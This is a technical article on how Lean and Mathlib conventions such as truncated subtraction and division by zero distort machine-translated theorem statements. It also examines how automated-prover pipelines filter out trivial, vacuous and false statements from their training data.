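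Tomb and Joshi, in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, use the proof instead to detect contradictory hypotheses. Automated program verifiers commonly prove that H implies C by showing that H and "not C" cannot both hold, just as any theorem can be rearranged into one ending in False. The solver can then report an unsatisfiable core, which is a contradictory subset of the assumptions. If "not C" is missing from the core, the solver has found a contradiction in H alone, and the proof is vacuous.

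## Truncated subtraction, division by zero and other default values

The contradiction in the divisor exercise came from a default value: Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty. Similarly, in Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0 and 1/2 is 0, so a translation model that copies the symbols of a textbook problem without working out what kind of numbers they represent may state a different theorem. That theorem can be trivially true, contradictory or false.

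### Why every function returns a value

Division of real numbers in Lean has the type `ℝ → ℝ → ℝ`, so it takes two real numbers and returns a real number. This type allows 0 as the divisor, so 1/0 must have a value, which Mathlib sets by convention. The table lists the conventions that matter most for machine-written statements.

| Expression | Value in Lean | Ordinary mathematics |
|---|---|---|
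| `2 - 3` in ℕ | 0 | −1 |
| `1 / 2` in ℕ | 0 | one half |
| `a / 0` | 0 | undefined |
| `n % 0` (remainder) | n | undefined |
| `Real.sqrt x` for x < 0 | 0 | no real value |
| `Real.log 0` | 0 | undefined |
| `Real.log x` for x < 0 | log(−x) | no real value |
| `deriv f x` where f has no derivative at x | 0 | undefined |
| Integral of a non-integrable function | 0 | undefined or infinite |
| `∑'` (infinite sum) of a non-summable series | 0 | usually undefined or infinite |

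The Lean Language Reference illustrates the conventions for natural numbers with examples such as 8 − 20 = 0 and 5 % 0 = 5. The second preserves the rule that a number equals divisor times quotient plus remainder, since 5 = 0 × 0 + 5. Division on natural numbers is a different operation from ordinary division and always rounds down, so 1/2 = 0 is not strictly a default value, but it causes the same kind of problem.

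The last row of the table depends on Mathlib's definition of summability, which requires a series to have the same sum in every order of its terms. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − … adds up to log 2 in the usual order, but other orders give other sums, so `∑'` returns 0 and the textbook equation is false in Lean. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound and also gets the value 0, so a prover can show that its sum is less than 1.

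Notation can also hide default values. In response to a list of common Lean traps in Voss (2025), *Documenting lean pitfalls*, Floris van Doorn gave the example of the supremum, or least upper bound, of all real numbers below −3. It should be −3, but one natural way of writing it in Lean gives 0. The Lean expression is a supremum over all real x of a second supremum over the proofs that x < −3. For x = 37 there are no such proofs, so the inner supremum defaults to 0, which is larger than every number below −3.

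### The case for the convention

Newcomers often worry that a hidden division by zero will let Lean accept a proof of 1 = 0. Boldt (2025) raised this worry in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, posted on the Lean community's forum after finishing an introductory book. Bhavik Mehta replied that the usual false proofs fail in Lean because each needs a theorem about division that does not apply.

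The best-known false proof that divides by zero starts from a = b = 1. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides and factoring gives (a − b)(a + b) = (a − b)b. Cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b, or 2 = 1. Mathlib's cancellation theorem requires a proof that a − b ≠ 0, which is impossible here because a = b. Dividing both sides by a − b without the theorem gives only 0 = 0, because Mathlib defines division by zero to return 0. Mathlib therefore puts the usual restrictions on division in its theorems instead of in the operation itself.

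Formulas would be much harder to write if each use of an operation required proof of its conditions, such as a nonzero divisor. Mathlib has a version of division that accepts only divisors already proved invertible, and Jireh Loreaux invited Boldt to use it to write 1/(2/3 + 4/5). Doing so requires proofs that 3, 5 and the whole denominator are nonzero before the expression can appear in a statement.

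A more radical alternative is to change the logic by adding a third truth value for formulas that contain undefined terms. Even x = x would then be defined only when x is. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, considers this approach in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* (2021). He objects that it confuses mathematics with computation and gives up classical logic for little in return.

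Paulson and Wayne (in *divide by zero*) both refer readers to Kevin Buzzard's blog post *Division by zero in type theory: a FAQ* (2020) for the full argument. Buzzard writes there that the value could just as well be 37. In the thread about pitfalls, he said he knew this was not quite accurate, since some junk values are better than others, but kept it to stress that there had to be a value. The identity (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c shows why 0 is better. At c = 0 it becomes 0 = 0 + 0 under Mathlib's convention, but it would become 37 = 74 if the default were 37. Mathlib can therefore state the identity without assuming c ≠ 0, so users don't have to prove this each time they apply it.

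A contributor to *Division and Mod by 0*, a discussion among users of the proof assistant Rocq, argues that an unguarded theorem proves more than the textbook version because it also covers division by zero. This is true, but the extra case reflects the library's convention, and few readers of the theorem will care about it.

### The cost when a machine writes the statement

Mehta conceded that the convention can lead to "reasonable looking statements not meaning what they should mean". Boldt's example was the substitution rule for integrals, which Mathlib states for an arbitrary function g. He worried that one integral might be 0 because it did not exist, while the other existed and equaled 0. Sébastien Gouëzel answered that a well-organized library should also have a theorem that one side is integrable exactly when the other is, and that Mathlib has this theorem right next to the substitution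 rule.

Mathlib's treatment of the Riemann zeta function is similarly careful. The function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but in Mathlib its value there is ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. James Hanson traced this to the convention 1/0 = 0. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the function's zeros, so if this value were 0, a formal statement of the hypothesis that didn't exclude 1 would be false for a reason unrelated to number theory. Mathlib contains a proof that the value is not 0, and its statement of the hypothesis excludes 1 anyway.

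A translation model's output has none of these safeguards. The model produces a single statement with no companion theorems, and nobody later tries to use the statement and finds it useless. The source problem rarely states the guards either, because authors omit them when readers can infer them from the symbols. Jason Rute had asked for a document to warn AI researchers about such problems before they embarrassed themselves. His request partly inspired Voss to write the list of pitfalls, which the Lean community put on its website in June 2025.

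Default values matter much less inside proofs than in statements. In their paper on *ProofVMM*, a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) give the example of a helper lemma, log(x/x) = 0. It holds even at x = 0, because Lean's default values make 0/0 = 0 and log 0 = 0. The lemma may look strange, but it cannot invalidate a theorem whose own statement is faithful, because the kernel checks every step that depends on it.

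### Trivially true

A standard exercise asks for a proof that 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n² < 1. Here is a Lean version in which every number is a natural number:

```lean
example (n : ℕ) : (∑ k ∈ Finset.Icc 2 n, 1 / k ^ 2) < 1 := by
  have h : ∀ k ∈ Finset.Icc 2 n, 1 / k ^ 2 = 0 := by
    intro k hk
    have hk2 : 2 ≤ k := (Finset.mem_Icc.mp hk).1
    exact Nat.div_eq_of_lt (by nlinarith)
  rw [Finset.sum_eq_zero h]
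  norm_num
```

`Finset.Icc 2 n` is the set of natural numbers from 2 to n. For each k in it, k² is at least 4, so 1 divided by k² rounds down to 0. The sum is therefore 0, and the statement reduces to 0 < 1. For n = 4, the real sum is 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16, or about 0.42, but Lean computes 0 + 0 + 0.

Over the real numbers, plain induction fails because knowing that a sum is below 1 does not show that it stays below 1 after adding another term. The usual solution uses the fact that 1/k² is less than 1/(k − 1) − 1/k. Adding up these differences from k = 2 to n gives 1 − 1/n, so the original sum is less than 1. A prover that trains on the natural-number version never needs this comparison.

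### Contradictory

Suppose a player with a points loses b points, which is more than she has, and then wins b points back. A translator might record this as two hypotheses about natural numbers, a < b and a − b + b = a. The second is true for all integers, but in the natural numbers a − b is 0 whenever a < b, so the left side equals b. For example, 2 − 5 + 5 equals 5 rather than 2. The second hypothesis therefore contradicts the first.

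```lean
example (a b : ℕ) (h : a < b) (h' : a - b + b = a) : False := by
  omega
```

Rounding can have the same effect. "Half of x is 5" might become the hypothesis in this example:

```lean
example (x : ℕ) (h : 1 / 2 * x = 5) : x = 10 := by
  simp at h
```

Lean evaluates 1/2 as 0, so the hypothesis reduces to 0 = 5 and the theorem is vacuous. The same proof would show that x = 7. If the translator writes "half of x" as `x / 2` instead, the hypothesis `x / 2 = 5` is no longer contradictory, but x can now be 10 or 11, so the theorem's conclusion that x = 10 doesn't follow and the theorem is false.

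### False

Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example in which a quantity P on day t is t² − 12t + 180, for t from 1 to 6, and the task is to find the day on which P = 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. The Lean version says that P = 160 exactly when t = 2, with t a natural number. Lean does the subtraction first, and 4 − 24 is 0 in the natural numbers, so P is 180 when t = 2. The same happens on all six days because t² is always less than 12t, so P is always 180 and the statement is false.

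FormalMATH problem 5164 compares two sets. M contains the numbers a² + 1 and N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers, and the problem claims that M is a proper subset of N. This table shows the elements of N for the first six values of b:

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in the integers | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

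M is {2, 5, 10, 17, …}. In the integers, N is {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, …}, so the claim is correct. In Lean's version, N is {5, 10, 17, …}, which lacks 2, so N is a proper subset of M instead.

The smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9 is 5, because n must exceed 4.5. The Lean statement is `IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5`, with no type given for n. Lean treats untyped numerals as natural numbers, so 1/2 is 0 and n/9 rounds down. The condition becomes 0 < n/9, which first holds at n = 9. Declaring n to be an integer would not help, since integer division also rounds.

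Truncation can exclude the correct answer to a competition problem. In another of Ammanamanchi and colleagues' examples, the task is to find all positive k and n such that 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ divides k⁴ + n². The only solution is k = 2 and n = 4, where 49 − 81 = −32 and 16 + 16 = 32. In Lean's natural numbers, 49 − 81 is 0, and 0 does not divide 32, so the pair given as the solution fails the divisibility condition in the Lean statement.

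Division by zero causes the same kind of failure when a translator starts counting at 0. One ProofNet exercise is to prove that (Σ aⱼbⱼ)² ≤ (Σ j·aⱼ²)(Σ bⱼ²/j), where j runs from 1 to n. In the Lean version, j runs from 0 to n − 1. With n = 1 and a₀ = b₀ = 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is (0 × 1)(1/0). Lean evaluates the right side as 0, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 0, which is false.

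These false statements cannot enter a training set with a proof, so unlike the sum of zeros and the contradictory hypotheses, they do not produce worthless theorems. A system that also looks for disproofs, as AlphaProof does, can disprove most of them by evaluating one case.

A statement can remain useful even when it relies on a default value. The inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 normally assumes that a and b are both at least 0. Mickus and Petkevičius consider a version that assumes only a + b ≥ 0. With a = 10 and b = −1, Lean sets √(−10) to 0, and 0 ≤ 4.5 is true. The other added cases are just as easy. Under their general rule, a formal statement whose domain has changed through default values cannot be compared with its source and earns no credit. But here, as they acknowledge, the Lean version is strictly stronger than the original, so anyone who proves it has also proved the original.

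### Finding missing guards

To find unguarded operations, Ammanamanchi and colleagues' checkers use a method they call semantic guard proving. For subtraction of natural numbers, it works as follows:

1. Lean reads the statement and works out the type of every expression, which reveals whether each minus sign means natural-number subtraction.
2. The checker finds every expression of the form a − b on natural numbers.
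3. For each one it creates a new goal, b ≤ a, and keeps the hypotheses available at that point.
4. It tries to prove the goal with three tactics: `assumption`, which looks for a hypothesis identical to the goal, `simp` and `omega`.
5. If all of them fail, it reports the subtraction.

The same procedure handles other operations with different guards, such as b ≠ 0 for a/b and 0 ≤ x for `Real.sqrt x`. It is better to prove the guard than to search the text for it. If a theorem contains n − 1 and assumes 0 < n, the guard 1 ≤ n does not appear in the statement, but `omega` can derive it. In the example about P, the guard is 12t ≤ t², which is false for every t from 1 to 6, so the checker reports the subtraction.

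Ammanamanchi and colleagues estimate that the tactics discharge about 60% of valid guards. The other 40% produce false alarms. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 subtractions, of which 950 have valid guards and 50 do not. The checker will flag all 50 and about 380 of the others, so fewer than one in eight flags will indicate a missing guard.

Many false alarms occur because a guard holds but is not stated as a hypothesis that the tactics can use. A structure, which bundles several pieces of data, may include the condition 0 < x as one of its fields. A variable may belong to a subtype, such as the positive real numbers, whose definition includes the guard. In the sum of n − i for i from 0 to n − 1, the bounds guarantee i ≤ n, but i ≤ n is not among the hypotheses. Other guards are too hard for the tactics to prove. In n² − n, the guard n ≤ n² always holds, but `omega` cannot prove it because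 it handles only linear arithmetic.

For such cases, Ammanamanchi and colleagues pass the flags to a language model with prompts that list useful facts, such as that a prime is at least 2. One entry, in the prompt about remainders, wrongly says that p being odd does not imply p ≠ 0. Since 0 is even, an odd p cannot be 0, and a model that relied on this entry would keep a false alarm for any division by an odd number.

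Even a subtraction that can truncate may do no harm. Mathlib proves, entirely in natural numbers, that 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) equals n(n − 1)/2. At n = 0 the subtraction truncates, but the factor n still makes the product 0. The division never rounds, because one of n and n − 1 is always even. A flag of this kind therefore means only that someone should compare the statement with its source, which is a lot of work for the 582 subtractions flagged in FormalMATH alone.

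Guard proving also misses some defects. The expression 1/2 passes a test for division by zero because 2 is not 0, so the test misses the rounding that ruined the sum of squares. The right guard for exact division requires the divisor to divide the other number. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use a separate checker to report integer divisions that round, and they treat its reports as informational because some of these divisions are deliberate.

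Guard proving is harder to trust when a hypothesis contains the truncated subtraction. In the natural numbers, a − b + b is the larger of a and b, so the hypothesis a − b + b = a implies b ≤ a. A tactic that can use this hypothesis will prove the guard b ≤ a and approve the subtraction. It will do so even if the statement also assumes a < b, because the two hypotheses contradict each other and anything follows from a contradiction. Guard proving is therefore unreliable on contradictory statements, and developers should test for contradictions before trusting its approval.

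### A catalogue of defaults for a language-model judge

Another approach is to tell a language model about the defaults and ask it to reason through them. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance system that breaks a hard theorem into smaller lemmas. A "sketch model" proposes the lemmas, and a separate language model judges whether each one is correct. That second model's prompt includes a document called "Lean 4 Corner Cases and Junk Values", which lists most of the defaults in the table above.

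The judge tries to prove the lemma or find a counterexample, then applies the catalogue. For an integral over an unbounded domain, it checks for a hypothesis that the function is integrable. For an infinite sum, it checks for a hypothesis of summability and whether the default value 0 would make the lemma false, as it would if the lemma stated that a positive number is at most the sum. If a lemma holds in ordinary mathematics but fails in Lean because of a default, the judge must mark it "Incorrect".

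This verdict directly affects training, because a single invalid lemma is enough to reject the whole sketch. If no lemma is invalid, the sketch model earns a reward of +1 when it proposes at least three lemmas, Lean accepts the structure and a second judging step gives a quality score of at least 0.7. In all other cases the reward is −1.

The instructions cover only defaults that make a lemma false, not those that make it true, so the sum of zeros could pass as correct and provable. This is reasonable for lemmas inside a proof, because the main theorem is fixed and a strange but true lemma cannot damage it. The second judging step also rejects trivial lemmas. But anyone who used the same catalogue to filter a training set would also have to check whether each statement would still be true if the operations had their ordinary meanings.

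The catalogue contains mistakes too. Like Ammanamanchi and colleagues, it lists `Real.log x` as 0 for every x ≤ 0, but Mathlib gives log(−x) when x is negative. A judge that followed the catalogue would reject the identity log(x²) = 2 log x, because at x = −3 the left side would be log 9 and the right side 0. In Lean both sides are 2 log 3, and Mathlib contains a proof of the identity for all real x.

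The catalogue's own example of an unprovable statement has a similar problem. The catalogue lists "the derivative of log is 1/x" as unprovable without a condition such as x ≠ 0. But when written with `deriv`, the statement is a Mathlib theorem for every real x. The logarithm has no derivative at 0, so the left side is 0 by default, and 1/0 is also 0. If the judge follows the catalogue, it could penalize the sketch model for a correct lemma.

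### Repairs

The most general repair is to convert natural numbers into integers before subtracting and into rational or real numbers before dividing. The conversion must come before the operation:

```lean
((a - b : ℕ) : ℤ)   -- subtracts first, so 2 - 3 gives 0
(a : ℤ) - b         -- converts first, so 2 - 3 gives -1
```

The example about P is easy to repair in the wrong place, because its Lean version first defines `P` by the formula and then says `P = 160`. Converting `P` to an integer in the second part would be too late, since Lean has already computed the value 180. The conversion belongs inside the formula:

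```lean
example (t : ℕ) (ht : 1 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 6) :
    (t : ℤ) ^ 2 - 12 * t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2 := by
  sorry
```

Numerals often need types as well. Lean's *Natural numbers*, a page from an older manual, shows that 10/4 evaluates to 2 and 5 − 10 to 0, while `(5:Int) - 10` gives −5. The statement about 1/2 < n/9 becomes correct when written as `IsLeast {n : ℤ | (1 / 2 : ℝ) < (n : ℝ) / 9} 5`. Readers cannot always see that a type is missing. In Voss's thread, Sabbir Rahman shows a hypothesis and a goal that Lean both displays as `y ^ 3 = 10`. The 3 is a natural number in one and a real number in the other, so the hypothesis does not prove the goal.

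Rearranging a formula can avoid the problem without any conversion. Writing P as t² + 180 − 12t gives the right value for every natural number t, because t² + 180 is always larger than 12t. The same change repairs FormalMATH 5164. An equation a/b = 3/4 can be rewritten as 4a = 3b if the statement also includes the condition b ≠ 0. Terence Tao suggested a similar trick for theorems about all n ≥ 1. Replacing n with n + 1 and stating the theorem for all natural numbers n turns any n − 1 in the formula into n.

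In analysis, the remedy is to use predicates that require the value to exist. Mathlib's `HasSum f s` means that the series f is summable with sum s, and `HasDerivAt` does the same for derivatives. `HasSum` doesn't cover a series such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − …, whose sum depends on the order of its terms, so its sum has to be stated as the limit of its partial sums.

Adding a guard as a hypothesis is often the simplest repair, and it is right when the source assumes the guard implicitly, as with b ≠ 0 in a fraction. But when the source allows the excluded cases, the guard removes part of the problem. The subtraction in the example about P would need the guard 12t ≤ t². For natural numbers this holds only if t is 0 or at least 12, but the problem already assumes that t is between 1 and 6. With the guard added, the checker would no longer flag the statement, but the statement would change from false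 to vacuous, and a prover could prove it in one line.

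## Goals that one automation call closes

With the wrong guard, the statement about P becomes vacuous and has a one-line proof. Many statements with no defect also have one-line proofs, and developers often remove these by running Lean's automation on every statement. The statements this filter removes depend on what each tactic can prove.

### What each call does

Each of these statements falls to a single call:

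```lean
example (n : ℕ) : n + 0 = n := by rfl
example : ∀ x : Fin 5, x * x ≠ 2 := by decide
example : (2 : ℝ) ^ 10 > 1000 := by norm_num
example (A : Set ℕ) : (A ∩ A) ∪ ∅ = A := by simp
example (a b : ℤ) (ha : a % 2 = 0) (hb : b % 2 = 0) :
    (a + b) % 2 = 0 := by omega
example (x y : ℝ) (h : x + y < 10) (hx : 4 < x) : y < 6 := by linarith
example (x y : ℝ) (hx : 1 < x) (hy : 1 < y) :
    x + y < x * y + 1 := by nlinarith
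example (P Q R : Prop) (h : P ∨ Q) (hP : P → R) (hQ : Q → R) : R := by aesop
```

`rfl` proves an equation whose two sides become identical once Lean unfolds the definitions. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so n + 0 reduces to n. `rfl` cannot prove 0 + n = n, which needs induction.

`decide` settles a goal by running an algorithm, so the goal cannot depend on any outside variables. `Fin 5` contains the numbers 0 to 4 with arithmetic modulo 5, and `decide` checks all five to confirm that no square leaves remainder 2. It cannot settle the third example, because no algorithm compares arbitrary real numbers. `norm_num` settles that example by doing arithmetic on explicit numerals and proving each step.

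`simp` rewrites the goal repeatedly with known equations and equivalences. It draws on a global set of lemmas tagged `@[simp]` (*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, 2026). The example uses two of these lemmas, A ∩ A = A and A ∪ ∅ = A.

`omega` and `linarith` both handle linear arithmetic, but over different numbers, according to the online Chinese guide *Lean 4 自动化内幕* ("Inside Lean 4 automation"). `omega` works on integers and natural numbers, handles remainders, and splits a truncated subtraction into its two cases. `linarith` works on the real numbers and cannot reason about divisibility. `omega` can therefore refute 2x = 1 for an integer x, while `linarith` cannot, because x = 1/2 is a solution if fractions are allowed. The Lean community's *Automation* page says that `omega` is not yet a full decision procedure, so it can fail on true statements of the kind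 it is meant to prove.

To prove y < 6, `linarith` assumes y ≥ 6 and adds this to 4 < x to get x + y > 10, which contradicts the first hypothesis. `nlinarith` does the same after multiplying pairs of known inequalities. In the example, it multiplies x − 1 > 0 by y − 1 > 0 to get xy − x − y + 1 > 0, which is the goal rearranged. `aesop` searches a tree of rules, and here it splits "P or Q" into two cases and applies the matching implication in each.

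### Trivial relative to what

A statement is trivial relative to a tool list, a library version and a time budget if some tool on the list, running with that version of the library, proves it within the budget. Changing any of the three can change the answer. This example changes only the library:

```lean
def twice (n : ℕ) : ℕ := n + n

example (n : ℕ) : twice n % 2 = 0 := by simp    -- fails

@[simp] theorem twice_eq (n : ℕ) : twice n = 2 * n := by
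  unfold twice
  omega

example (n : ℕ) : twice n % 2 = 0 := by simp    -- succeeds
```

At first `simp` has no lemma about `twice`, and `omega` would also fail because it does not unfold custom definitions. Once someone tags `twice_eq` as a simp lemma, `simp` rewrites the goal as a claim about 2n, for which it already has a lemma.

A longer tool list or a larger budget can only increase the number of trivial statements. A new `simp` lemma can also reduce it, because `simp` may then rewrite a goal into a form that its other lemmas don't match. *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) calls the form `simp` produces "rather unpredictable" and warns that a badly chosen lemma can make it loop forever.

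The tools also get stronger. Lean 4.22, released in August 2025, introduced `grind`, a tactic in which several reasoning engines share a growing list of facts. Lean 4.26, released four months later, added new ways to control which theorems `grind` uses, according to its release notes in the Lean Language Reference. A list of "non-trivial" statements from early 2025 therefore needs retesting.

The wording of the formal statement also affects whether automation can prove it. *Beyond Correctness* describes a novelty checker that tries `decide`, `norm_num`, `simp`, `omega` and `tauto`, a tactic for propositional logic, for 10 seconds each, and then `aesop` for 30. Two of its results changed between runs. In earlier runs, `tauto` proved that a connected graph without cycles is a tree, because the translation model had defined a tree as exactly that. In the reported run, the model worded the statement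 differently and `tauto` failed. For the claim that a sum of four even numbers is even, `aesop` proved the reported version but had overrun its time limit more than tenfold on an earlier, more complicated one. So a verdict of "trivial" applies only to one translation of a problem, and a different translation of the same problem may pass the filter.

### Filters and their yields

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, needed many theorems to train a model to shorten proofs. They found that Goedel-Pset consists mostly of calculations, and estimated from keywords such as "prove" and "show" that only 5% of its entries are real proof problems. To get better material, they had a model turn written solutions into proof sketches with a few intermediate steps, each left unproved with `sorry`. They then extracted every unproved step as a separate theorem, which gave them 518,000.

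Some of these steps were too small to be useful. In one printed sketch, the first step only repeats a hypothesis. (Gu and colleagues write that `rfl` proves it, but the tactic that does so is `assumption`.) To remove such steps, Gu and colleagues wrote a combined tactic called AUTO, which tries 16 tactics in turn. These include seven of the eight described above and a faster variant of the other, `decide`. AUTO removed 41% of the theorems and left 307,000. A strong prover then proved 145,000 of those, with four attempts at each.

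AUTO is stronger than calling its tactics separately, because each tactic works on what the previous ones left. For example, `ring_nf` can simplify an equation that `linarith` then proves. A theorem that AUTO closes may therefore need several steps, and running the same tactics in another order could give a different result.

*LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) used two filters in sequence. OpenAI's o3 model generated 12,289 variations on the theorems in 40 Mathlib files, of which 10,950 were valid Lean. The tactic `exact?`, which searches the library for a theorem that proves the goal directly, reduced these to 4,130. `aesop` then proved 354 of those, about 9%, leaving 3,776.

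The 9% and AUTO's 41% measure different things. AUTO includes `exact?`, while in Onda and colleagues' pipeline `exact?` had already removed 62% of the valid conjectures before `aesop` ran. They also used Lean 4.18, which predates `grind`. A conjecture that survives the filter may still be easy or false. When they gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2 192 unfiltered conjectures about topology, it proved 47 of them in 128 attempts each, and some of the others were false.

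Developers don't always publish such numbers. *Aristotle* (2025), which describes a prover by the company Harmonic, mentions filtering proofs by "measures of nontriviality" but gives neither the measures nor the yield.

### Asking a model whether a statement is too simple

Xin and colleagues added a grading step to DeepSeek-Prover because many machine-translated statements were too simple. The step discards statements graded "fair" or "poor". They report that the grades matched human intuition in a manual review, but do not report how many statements this step removed on its own. If each source problem produced one statement, grading and hypothesis rejection together removed 18% of the statements.

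None of the grading criteria concerns automation, so grading and a tactic filter can give different results. One translation that Xin and colleagues present as a success states that if three vectors satisfy a·b = −3, a·c = 4 and b·c = 6, then b·(7c − 2a) = 48. It faithfully translates a reasonable school exercise, but the printed proof is a single call to `linarith`. The proof of the binomial exercise, which they praise as faithful although its conclusion is nearly empty, takes one call to `simp` and one to `aesop`.

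Training on proofs with high grades produced a better prover than training on the same amount of proofs with low grades. This suggests that the grading is useful, but not necessarily that it measures difficulty. The grading prompt included sample statements from the validation half of miniF2F, so a high grade may partly reflect resemblance to the benchmark.

### Cases that a filter gets wrong

Some deep theorems have one-line proofs because somebody has already proved them. Mathlib contains the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, in the form that some prime is at least as large as any given n:

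```lean
example (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ p.Prime := Nat.exists_infinite_primes n
```

When the developer of the novelty checker had Euclid's and Euler's proofs of this theorem formalized, both formal proofs consisted of this one citation. *Beyond Correctness* therefore treats success with `exact?` as evidence that a result already exists and leaves it out of the triviality test, whereas AUTO treats it as a reason to discard the statement. Either choice can be right, depending on how the dataset is used. A statement that needs only a citation tests the wrong skill in a benchmark of reasoning, but it has some value as training data because a prover has to learn which of Mathlib's roughly 300,000 declarations to cite.

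A specialized tactic can also make a hard theorem look trivial. `norm_num` now proves in one step that √2 is irrational. The novelty checker disables `norm_num` whenever a statement contains the word "Irrational", so that it doesn't mark this famous theorem as trivial. This exception covers only one word, and the next specialized extension to `norm_num` will need another.

Triviality filters are also a poor way to judge what belongs in a library. The lemma A ∪ ∅ = A is trivial, but `simp` relies on thousands of lemmas like it in Mathlib. *Beyond Correctness* cites a network analysis in which the second most used declaration in Mathlib was the fact that everything equals itself, with 69,580 uses, while the Chinese remainder theorem was not in the top hundred. Testing a lemma already tagged `@[simp]` is also circular, because `simp` can prove it using the lemma itself. In the example above,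 `simp` would close `twice_eq` once it was tagged.

The most misleading case is a statement that automation closes only because its hypotheses clash:

```lean
example (x : ℕ) (h : x < 0) : x ^ 2 = 57 := by simp at h
```

No natural number is below 0, so `simp` reduces `h` to False and finishes the proof without using the conclusion. `omega` would also succeed. A successful call to such a tactic often doesn't reveal that the hypotheses were contradictory, because these tactics routinely add the negation of the goal to the hypotheses and look for a contradiction. The Lean Language Reference says `grind` makes "no operational distinction" between the conclusion and the premises. The opaque-goal test shows whether the hypotheses alone were enough to close the goal.

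The sketch printed in *ProofOptimizer* also has contradictory hypotheses, though they are less obvious. It concerns a sequence a that grows by 2 at each step and a sequence b that doubles, with a(1) = b(1) = 1. The source numbers the terms from 1, but the Lean version includes a(0), which must be −1. This contradicts another hypothesis, `0 < a`, which rules out negative values. A second contradiction comes from the hypothesis that the first three terms of b sum to 7. The intended terms are 1, 2 and 4, but Lean adds b(0), b(1) and b(2), which sum to 3.5. Every theorem extracted from this sketch inherits the contradictions, including the one that Gu and colleagues print as an example, a(n) = 2n − 1. AUTO could easily have missed them, since they appear only when a tactic uses a(0) or b(0).

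A filter that discards a vacuous statement as trivial does little harm beyond mislabeling it. The label matters when developers keep the easy statements for another use. Onda and colleagues keep the conjectures that `aesop` proves and use them for reinforcement learning, so any vacuous ones go into training. Testing for contradictions first would avoid this.

### The pass rate as a filter

A filter can use a prover's success rate on each statement instead of a list of tactics. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu et al., 2025) let a model attempt each statement eight times and kept those it proved one to four times. Its predecessor, *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), kept those with 2 to 16 successes in 32 attempts.

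The reason lies in the training method. For each statement the model writes a group of 24 proofs, and each proof receives the score

(R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where R is the proof's reward, which depends mainly on whether Lean accepts it. If all 24 succeed, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to learn from the comparison, so the method skips the group. The same applies if all 24 fail. A model that proves a statement 99% of the time will succeed in all 24 attempts with probability 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, so most of the computation spent on that statement is wasted.

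This filter removes both trivial and false statements without anyone having to tell them apart. Its selection depends on the model. From the same source of problems, Ji and colleagues obtained 3,800 statements for one starting model and 1,700 for another. Eight attempts are a small sample, so a statement that the model proves 5% of the time has a one in three chance of entering the set, and one that it proves half the time has a 37% chance of being left out. As with AlphaProof's priorities, the filter also keeps vacuous statements whose contradictions are moderately hard to find.

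*BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version of the idea, used in ByteDance's prover of the same name. In each round, the system first searches with only the tactics the current model rates most likely. It removes any statement it proves this way from the collection and keeps the proof out of the training data. Between two sample rounds, the average length of the proofs found rose from 10.2 tactics to 16.7. The ByteDance team attributes the increase to the improving model, but part of it must come from the filter, because removing the easiest statements raises the average length of the remaining proofs.

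Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that filtering whole problems is too coarse, so BFS-Prover-V2, the second version of the system, filters single steps. It drops the steps to which the model already assigns a probability near one, and also those with the lowest probabilities, which tend to be needlessly complicated. An easy step can therefore be removed while the rest of its proof is kept.

### Does removing easy statements make a better prover?

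Saving computation is a fairly weak reason to filter out these goals. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024) reports a search that took about 21,364 processor-days, but the easier problems tended to be solved in early rounds and used no resources after that. Most of the computation in such a search goes to statements that resist proof. Filtering itself also takes fairly little computation. Trying the novelty checker's six tactics on all 1.64 million statements in Goedel-Pset would take at most about 1,500 processor-days, not counting the time to load Mathlib.

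Training on easy statements can teach a prover to rely on a narrow set of tactics. In *MPS-Prover*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that very short proofs mostly use a few tactics such as `rfl`, `simp_all` and `nlinarith`. They also describe how provers that see general-purpose tactics too often in training keep proposing them where they achieve nothing.

A weak prover, however, may need easy statements to get started. If it can't prove any statement in its collection, expert iteration gives it nothing to train on. *TheoremLlama* (2024) found that performance fell when training examples were not ordered from easy to hard. *Training a First-Order Theorem Prover from Synthetic Data* (2021), a study of provers for a simpler logic, concluded that its models learned useful strategies even from simple generated problems. In the DeepSeek-Prover experiment, training only on the statements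 with low grades still improved the model. None of these results shows that easy statements remain useful once a prover is strong.

Liang and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of removing such goals. They dropped every theorem that their prover had proved in three steps or fewer, which cut the training data by about 40%, and report that performance did not suffer. They argue that the last steps of a long proof look much like an easy problem, so the model still gets plenty of practice. This explanation makes most sense for a prover that works step by step, as theirs does.

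The experiment does not settle the matter for automation filters, because proof length is a different criterion. A three-step proof can contain a clever idea, and some trivial statements have long proofs. Gu and colleagues shortened machine-written miniF2F proofs from an average of 334 tokens to 75, and a significant number shrank to a single step, typically one automation call. Liang and colleagues also chose their cut-off by comparing limits of two, three, four and five steps, all of which remove some data.

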